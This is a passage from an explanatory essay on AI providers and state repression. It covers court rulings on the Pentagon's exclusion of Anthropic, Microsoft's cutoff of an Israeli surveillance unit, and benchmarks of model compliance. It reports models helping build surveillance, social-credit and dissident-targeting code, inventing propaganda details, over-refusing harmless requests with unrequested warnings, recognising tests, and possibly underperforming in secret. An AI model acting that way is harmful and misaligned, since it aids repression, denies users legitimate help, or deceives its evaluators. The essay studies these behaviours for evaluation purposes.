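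Lin's free-speech ruling applies a test for retaliation. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's hostility "through the press". The contract had included the same two limits for two years, and no one in the government had called them a security risk. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

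She also found that the designation did not fit the older law, because that law concerns covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but its letters did not do so. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to cut all ties.

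The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns only the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance such risks.

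The wording of the laws probably contributed to the different results. The older law covers an adversary who may "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law covers any person who may "manipulate" how a product works. Read broadly, "manipulate" could include training a model to decline certain tasks. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The objection is serious because, on the broad reading, almost any safety feature a supplier builds in could count as a risk.

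Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson based her dissent on the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, all three judges had declined to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, weighing possible losses to one company against interference with the military's choice of AI "during an active military conflict".

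On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

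For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. The two courts disagree about why the government acted, but neither gave a provider the right to impose limits on the government and keep its contract. Lin protected Anthropic's statements about its limits. Guariglia (2026), whose employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had filed briefs for Anthropic, notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. A provider that declined quietly might therefore have a weaker free-speech claim than one that declined in public.

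### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Intelligence sources told the journalists that the archive had helped officers find grounds to arrest or blackmail people. Microsoft's terms forbade using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review by the company had found no evidence of a violation. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting for months against the company's work for the Israeli military.

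Microsoft ordered a new review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account. It had not read the stored calls, because it had promised its customers privacy. Microsoft was in a better position than Anthropic, since it ran the servers and could switch the services off, but it still needed journalists to tell it where to look.

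The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the archive within days of the first article, before Microsoft acted, and that sources expected it to go to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept providing Israel with other services, including cybersecurity. The refusal disrupted one surveillance program and made it more expensive, but nothing in the public record suggests that it ended the program.

### What refusing cost, and what it changed

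What a provider loses by refusing seems to depend mostly on the customer's power over it. Microsoft refused service to one part of a foreign government's ministry and is not known to have suffered any official penalty. Anthropic, which refused its own government, estimated that the full set of measures against it would cut its revenue from defense-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

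Those billions are the company's own forecast, and Lin's injunction suspended most of the measures within a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. Anthropic could also afford a long fight in two courts, while a small company with one government customer might have signed.

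It's harder to find evidence that the refusal protected anyone. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's agreement soon supported his claim. Nobody can show that Anthropic prevented mass surveillance of Americans, because nobody has shown that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for it. Still, Claude was hard to give up. The Pentagon wanted six months to replace it, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

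The refusal affected other suppliers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI tightened its contract language while the dispute was in the news. This gives some support to Glover's claim that open refusal weakens the pressure on everyone else, although OpenAI was also responding to its own critics.

The punishment may instead discourage cautious providers from asking for limits on what the American military does with their models. Lawyers cited in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which goes further than the D.C. Circuit's ruling requires. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns of greater uncertainty for all contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).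 If the ruling stands, a provider that wants such limits risks losing the military's contractors as customers too.

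## Tests of whether models comply

The companies' written rules forbid much repressive work, but their models may not follow them. Researchers can check with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of requests and a method for scoring the answers. Older benchmarks mostly covered crimes such as fraud and terrorism. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks about censorship, propaganda, surveillance and political power.

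### Blunt requests and routine code

Hall based the 138 scenarios of the Dictatorship Eval on the methods of past authoritarian governments. The scenarios include building a surveillance system, spreading disinformation and searching a company's user data for its critics. In March 2026, Hall tested five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Other models, in rotation, graded each answer out of 5. A score of 4 or more counted as resistance, meaning the model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

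The scenarios had six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the requests were blunt, and Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted all of them. Gemini resisted most, Grok complied with half and DeepSeek complied with nearly 80 percent. GPT-5.4, for instance, declined to build a system that would disrupt protests and identify the organizers by their faces. DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorized protests. Resistance generally fell as the levels got harder, most sharply for Grok and DeepSeek.

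At the hardest level, each model got a small, ordinary programming task on software whose files clearly showed its repressive purpose. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in the database of a social credit system. Claude added logging to a program that gave worse answers to people it had identified as critics of a company. In a rare refusal, Claude would not improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

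The results on code probably matter more for real operations than the blunt refusals do. The developers of the Chinese monitoring tool that OpenAI exposed in 2025 asked ChatGPT to debug their code, and an engineer at a police contractor would have little reason to describe the job as repression.

Hall concludes that models cannot yet evaluate the systems they help to build. The results fit about as well with the explanation that a model sometimes notices the purpose and does the job anyway. Claude once completed an edit while warning that the code raised a significant concern. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by asking each model afterwards what it thought the software was for. The remedy depends on the answer, since a model that misses the purpose needs to pay more attention to context, while one that notices it and carries on needs different training.

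The benchmark has other limits. Hall had not yet checked the automated grades against human ones. The results also don't show how the models treat harmless versions of the same tasks, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. And because the benchmark tests the public version of a model, it can't show what the head of an AI company could make the model do by having it changed.

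### Anthropic's tests of its own models

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report it released with the model in May, Hall's benchmark inspired a new measure called "Undermining liberal democracy". The measure covers cases where a model willingly helps with coups, election tampering, or politically motivated government surveillance, censorship or intimidation.

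The measure is part of a much larger automated audit, which has no fixed list of requests. Another AI model, the investigator, improvises from a short description of a scenario. It can play the user, invent documents and tools, and start again if a conversation is unproductive. Anthropic ran about 2,600 of these investigations for each model it tested, and a judge model scored each one on several dozen kinds of behavior. Improvisation makes the audit harder to prepare for than a fixed list, but also harder for outsiders to repeat.

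In the newsletter Free Systems, Hall wrote that Opus 4.8 had improved on the measure, that Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to do even better, and that Anthropic was using the benchmark to both train and test its models. The system card supports only a looser connection. In it, Anthropic calls its measure "inspired by" the benchmark and says its alignment tests don't reuse prompts or detailed scenarios from training. Hall wants future scenarios kept secret because a model can learn the scenarios in a test without learning to recognize repression elsewhere.

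Anthropic found a weakness much like the one in Hall's coding tasks in another of its tests. The company gave its models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, including surveillance and unauthorized data collection, and ran each task twice. Opus 4.8 refused 81.7 percent of the time, down from 89.3 percent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed most of the decline to the newer model being more willing to start a task without considering whether it might be harmful. For example, it tended to treat requests to collect public data as simple technical work. Most of the surveillance operations that AI companies have exposed began by collecting posts and profiles.

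The models did much better on elections. Anthropic wrote 300 requests that broke its election rules and 300 legitimate ones, based on patterns in real use. Opus 4.8 gave harmless answers to all the forbidden requests and refused only one of the legitimate ones. Ambiguous requests were harder. One user asked for voter messages containing wrong information about an election. Opus 4.8 corrected the error and warned of a possible legal problem, but wrote the messages without asking what they were for. Anthropic's reviewers would have preferred it to ask first. The correction still removed most of the risk, because a message with the right polling day can't mislead people about when to vote.

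Scores were also lower in longer exchanges. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100 percent of single election requests and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent. In simulated conversations that went through an influence operation step by step, the figures fell to 94 percent for Opus 4.7 and 90 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

To measure what its models could do if they didn't refuse, Anthropic also tested versions with reduced safety training. It told them to run a campaign of fake accounts on a simulated social network to depress turnout for one candidate. The Opus 4.8 version met 73 percent of the 70 success criteria, up from 57 percent for the Opus 4.7 version. Anthropic judged that the model would still need a good deal of human direction. Because of their full safety training, the ordinary versions refused essentially from the first message.

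Anthropic's later models have roughly followed this pattern. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 behaved roughly comparably to Opus 4.8 in its tests. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 added an election test with longer conversations, in which Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline replies than Opus 4.8 did.

### Requests to gain or take power

Repression is one way of taking power from people, and a model might object to taking power, to the method, or to neither. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested whether models object to taking power itself by writing requests that name no method and involve nothing illegal, such as one from a user who wants a license that a competitor now holds. They sent 576 such requests and 192 controls to 12 American and 12 Chinese models.

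| Type of request | What would happen | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | Nobody's power changes, but an assistant might decline for other reasons | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabbing most often and self-empowerment least often among the three types of request that shift power. Their refusal rate for power grbbing was about 6 percentage points higher than the sum of the other two. Martorell and colleagues hypothesize that models may resist the entrenchment of power.

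The controls make that reading less certain. Models refused control requests, which included dark fiction, one-sided arguments on divisive subjects and explanations of how a scam works, almost as often as they refused power grabs. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 percent to 35.2 percent across models. A model that refused many requests of one type also tended to refuse many of the others, so much of the variation seems to come from general caution rather than any attitude to power.

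Models refused more often when a larger group would lose power. They refused 13.8 percent of power grabs against an individual and 41.3 percent of those against a whole society, while refusals of the controls showed no such trend. Most people would probably agree that taking over a society is worse than taking a colleague's job. But a government usually persecutes its critics one at a time, so a model that refuses mainly when the target is large could still help with much of that persecution. PowerBench doesn't test this, since none of its requests involve persecution.

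Martorell and colleagues then gave the two parties nationalities. Models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take it from others. The odds of refusal were about 16 percent lower when the United States would lose power. When nobody would lose power, the models slightly favored American users. The models showed no overall bias for or against China, although they were more willing to help its allies and neutral countries take power from China than to help China take power from them. Nationality had no detectable effect in the controls.

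These differences are real but small. When the United States or one of its allies faced China or one of China's allies, swapping the two sides changed the refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. Chinese and American models also leaned the same way, which is more surprising because in the experiments on censorship by chatbots, Chinese models refused far more requests for political activity set in China than American models did. The results may differ because PowerBench's requests are about promotions, markets and status as well as government, and Chinese censorship rules have little bearing on most of those.

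Models also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, especially if the request was for help taking power from an individual. This could matter if agents start delegating parts of an operation to one another.

The models gave all of these answers with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, turning it on lowered the refusal rate on average. PowerBench may therefore understate how much help people get from reasoning models.

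### Surveillance, censorship and political manipulation

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 requests in seven categories, written with a language model's help. Many are modeled on historical abuses. The table gives results for plain requests in the three categories closest to the tasks discussed here. Each figure is the percentage of answers that an automated classifier judged to fulfill the harmful request.

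| Model | Censorship | Political manipulation | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7 | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 2.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.3 | 9.9 | 25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.3 | 49.4 | 36.0 |

Every model in the table except Mistral's helped more with surveillance than with political manipulation. This fits the later findings about code and data collection, because surveillance requests often resemble engineering tasks. The open-weight models at the bottom complied most, but they are much smaller than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness. All five models are now old.

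About a fifth of the requests ask for an opinion, such as whether a government may hide data about an environmental disaster to prevent panic. A model that answers one may have poor judgment, but answering is not an act of censorship.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* covers surveillance in more detail. In spring 2026, its researchers typed 55 plain requests into ChatGPT's public website without logging in, and read every answer themselves. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55, or 60 percent. It did so for six of the seven requests about infrastructure, such as camera networks, but for only four of the 11 about disinformation and censorship.

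The requests explain much of the difference between this result and Hall's finding, from the same spring, that GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request. Hall's blunt requests announced an authoritarian aim, whereas *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* includes tasks that a city or an employer might pay for, such as reading license plates across a metropolitan area. Some of the 33 answers could therefore serve legitimate clients, but others, including advice on hiding microphones in an apartment building, are much harder to defend. The two tests may also have used different versions of the model, since the website didn't disclose which one was answering.

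The researchers warn that the 60 percent figure applies only to their own set of requests, not to how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. They adjusted their early requests after seeing ChatGPT's answers because they wanted to learn what harmful answers contain. The study is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT will give such help than of how often it does.

### Propaganda and persuasion

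*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests models on claims from current influence operations, because made-up requests may not resemble what propagandists actually want written. Each week its system collects about a million items from media outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It picks out claims that would be especially harmful if many people believed them, discards any that a fact-check finds true, and asks 17 models to write posts supporting 50 of the rest. A model's "integrity" is the share of its answers that neither repeat the claim at full strength nor make it worse.

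In July 2026 integrity ranged from 9.3 percent for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to 91 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistral's three models exaggerated the propagandists' claims in more than 60 percent of their answers, for instance by inventing sources or details. Claude Opus 5 repeated or exaggerated claims in 13.2 percent of its answers, compared with about 3 percent for the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 therefore did worse than Opus 4.8 on this independent test, although it had done better on Anthropic's own election test.

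None of the requests mentioned propaganda or the source of the claim. A citizen who believed the claim could send the same request and post the result under their own name, which would not be voter manipulation as defined here. A low integrity score is therefore weaker evidence of a moral failure than it looks. The invented details are easier to condemn because they would mislead that citizen too.

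FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, tests whether a model will try to persuade someone, whether or not the attempt would work. Its first study, *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), covered six kinds of topic, from facts to conspiracy theories and clearly harmful acts. Researchers classified each model's opening reply as an attempt to persuade, a refusal, or neither. Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026) that new GPT and Claude models almost never complied on subjects such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

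A month later, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of Hall's blunt requests. Google may have changed the model between versions, or Gemini may treat persuasion more leniently than surveillance. Either way, a model's response to one kind of request doesn't reliably predict its response to another. Recruiting for a violent movement is also far more extreme than most voter manipulation, so a model could do very well on Kowal and colleagues' extreme topics and still write a misleading leaflet.

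### Refusing people who deserve help

A model can score well on harmful requests by refusing almost everything, so a fair test also has to include requests that deserve help. Quelle and colleagues added 50 harmless political statements, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and asked for posts about those too. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70 percent of these requests, partly because it added unrequested advice on journalistic ethics. GPT-5.4 Mini complied with 96 percent.

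GPT-5.4 Mini also complied with 34 percent of the propaganda requests, compared with 9 percent for Haiku. The gap in compliance between harmless and harmful requests was 63 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 61 for Haiku, so the two models were about equally good at telling them apart, but Haiku complied less often with both kinds. Haiku therefore better suits someone who mainly fears propaganda, while GPT-5.4 Mini better suits a teacher who wants material for a class on current events.

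Censorship can also look like safety in such a test. A model that refuses to discuss Taiwan at all will also refuse to spread propaganda about it, which raises its integrity score. When the statements were true but critical of China, DeepSeek V4 Flash's compliance fell from 96 percent to 18 percent. Kimi K3's fell from 88 percent to 24 percent, partly because its provider blocked 55 of the 200 requests before they reached the model. Audits of what chatbots withhold have found the same pattern.

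Pattison and colleagues measured how often models fail to help people resist unjust rules, and found that they failed about three quarters of the time. The models helped with only 4.2 percent of requests to evade fair rules, so they did distinguish fair rules from unjust ones, but not nearly enough. They helped most often, 32.9 percent of the time, when the body behind the rule had no right to impose it. A dissident under an illegitimate government would presumably fall into that group, where about two thirds of users still got no usable help.

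OpenAI's models look worse in these figures than in Hall's. GPT-5.4 resisted all of Hall's blunt authoritarian requests, but the five versions of it that Pattison and colleagues tested helped with only 8 to 11 percent of requests to get around unjust rules. Letting the model reason first made almost no difference. Grok 4 complied with half of Hall's blunt requests and also helped people facing unjust rules more often than any other model tested. Taken alone, the results for these two models might suggest that developers have to choose between refusing authoritarian requests and helping people who face unjust rules.

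Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of Hall's blunt requests, and Pattison and colleagues rank the Claude and Gemini models best in their test at considering whether a rule is legitimate. No model both helped most people facing unjust rules and refused most of those evading fair ones, but the two goals don't seem incompatible.

The cases are an imperfect stand-in for political dissent. Only about a tenth concern national governments, and many involve landlords, employers or homeowners' associations. The test also excludes cases in which the injustice isn't obvious. Governments usually have an argument on their side, and models might do even worse in those cases.

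### Doing the job badly in secret

None of these tests accounts for a model that accepts a task and deliberately does it badly. A judge who read a few paragraphs of its confident but poor code might record compliance.

Anthropic's automated monitoring of Opus 4.8 inside the company found no case of the model deliberately doing badly on a test. The monitoring could have missed such cases, because a model that fails on purpose can look much like one that lacks the skill.

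Researchers could check for deliberate failure by comparing a model's performance on matched tasks. They could ask it to build a spam classifier and an equally difficult classifier for posts that criticize a government, then measure how well each works. If the second did much worse and the model had not mentioned any reluctance, its apparent help would be covert sabotage.

Open reluctance is easier to measure. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 4.8 on harmless safety research, the model almost never refused outright but partly refused 14.1 percent of the time, according to Anthropic. Users can at least see a partial refusal and give the work to someone else.

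### Who decides what counts as a refusal

The benchmarks also disagree about what they are counting.

| Test | What counts as resisting or refusing | Who judges | Comparison with human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | A score of at least 4 out of 5 | Several models in rotation | Planned |
| Martorell and colleagues | Nothing significant that advances the user's goal | A DeepSeek model | Agreed on 88% of 60 answers |
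| Quelle and colleagues | The harmful claim is missing or toned down | A Mistral model | Agreed on 92% |
| Pattison and colleagues | No advice the user could act on | GPT-5.4 | Near-perfect agreement on 200 answers |
| *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* | No substantive help with the request | The researchers | Two models agreed with them on 85% to 96% |

A model's reputation can depend on which answers a test counts as compliance. In Quelle and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the propaganda claim at full strength in 44.5 percent of its answers, which gives it an integrity score of 55.5 percent. But it wrote a post every time, and many of the posts kept a weaker version of the claim. If every post counted as compliance, the score would be zero. Quelle and colleagues' rule is more sensible, because a weaker claim helps the propagandist less, but a reader who saw only the score might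 wrongly assume that the model refused more than half the time.

Scores from different classifiers are even harder to compare. Pandey and colleagues scored the same answers with two. The first checks whether an answer fulfills the harmful request, and the second gives partial credit for how specific and convincing it is. On censorship, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.4 by the first method and 15.1 by the second. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* used the same two methods, but there the first gave the higher score on the plain requests, 57 compared with 35. A vague, half-helpful answer raises one score and not the other, so which score is higher depends on the kind of answers a model tends to give.

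A judge's instructions also affect its scores. The surveillance researchers had GPT-5 score the same answers twice. With a brief instruction, it agreed with them 84.5 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 92.7 percent when they told it that an answer could open with a refusal and still count as compliance if it went on to help. Most of the remaining disagreements were about answers with only a little practical detail, which people might also score differently.

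### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. To check whether Opus 4.8 could recognize tests, Anthropic showed it simulated conversations and real ones from inside the company, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The model easily told the fully simulated conversations from the real ones. It had more trouble when Anthropic built the test from an actual programming session and included a working computer. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 distinguished real tasks from artificial copies of them with 79 percent accuracy.

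A model that can recognize a test may not behave differently because of it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested, the model's behavior changed only modestly. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one company's models and covers bad behavior in general. It does not report political requests separately.

The concern that models recognize tests is greatest for blunt requests, on which they do best. Few real officials would type that they want to persecute dissidents, so such a request may suggest a test. Hall's coding tasks looked much more like normal work, and the models complied. No one has shown that awareness of testing explains the difference. Models could also give less weight to a request's purpose when fixing a bug. Researchers could get a good check by hiding test requests among real ones from an ordinary working day.

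### From the laboratory to a million requests

Benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful requests than a provider normally sees, so a filter that scores well on one can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 asks for help with repression, and that a provider's filter catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 90 of the 100 repressive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags would be right, or about one in 112.

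On a benchmark with 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, the same filter would flag 270 harmful requests and three harmless ones. About 99 percent of its flags would be right. That share is so high because half of the benchmark's requests are harmful, not because the filter is better at telling them apart there.

For half of its flags to be right in ordinary use, the filter could wrongly flag only about one ordinary request in 11,000. A test with 300 harmless requests is far too small to detect an error rate that low. Even a filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests has about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 300. Opus 4.8 mistakenly refused only one request on Anthropic's election test, which is a good result, but it can't show how many honest users the model would turn away among millions.

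How a provider should respond to a flag depends heavily on these numbers. Refusing every flagged request would turn away about 111 honest users for each repressive one stopped, and reporting every flag to the police would report innocent people in the same proportion. Asking what the work is for takes an honest user a few seconds.

The provider could also check each flagged request again. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would again flag 81 of the repressive requests and about 100 ordinary ones, so 45 percent of the remaining flags would be right. The two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 repressive requests. But two filters trained on similar examples tend to make the same mistakes, so a second filter run on the same text would help less than this. An investigator could get new evidence by looking at the account's other requests.
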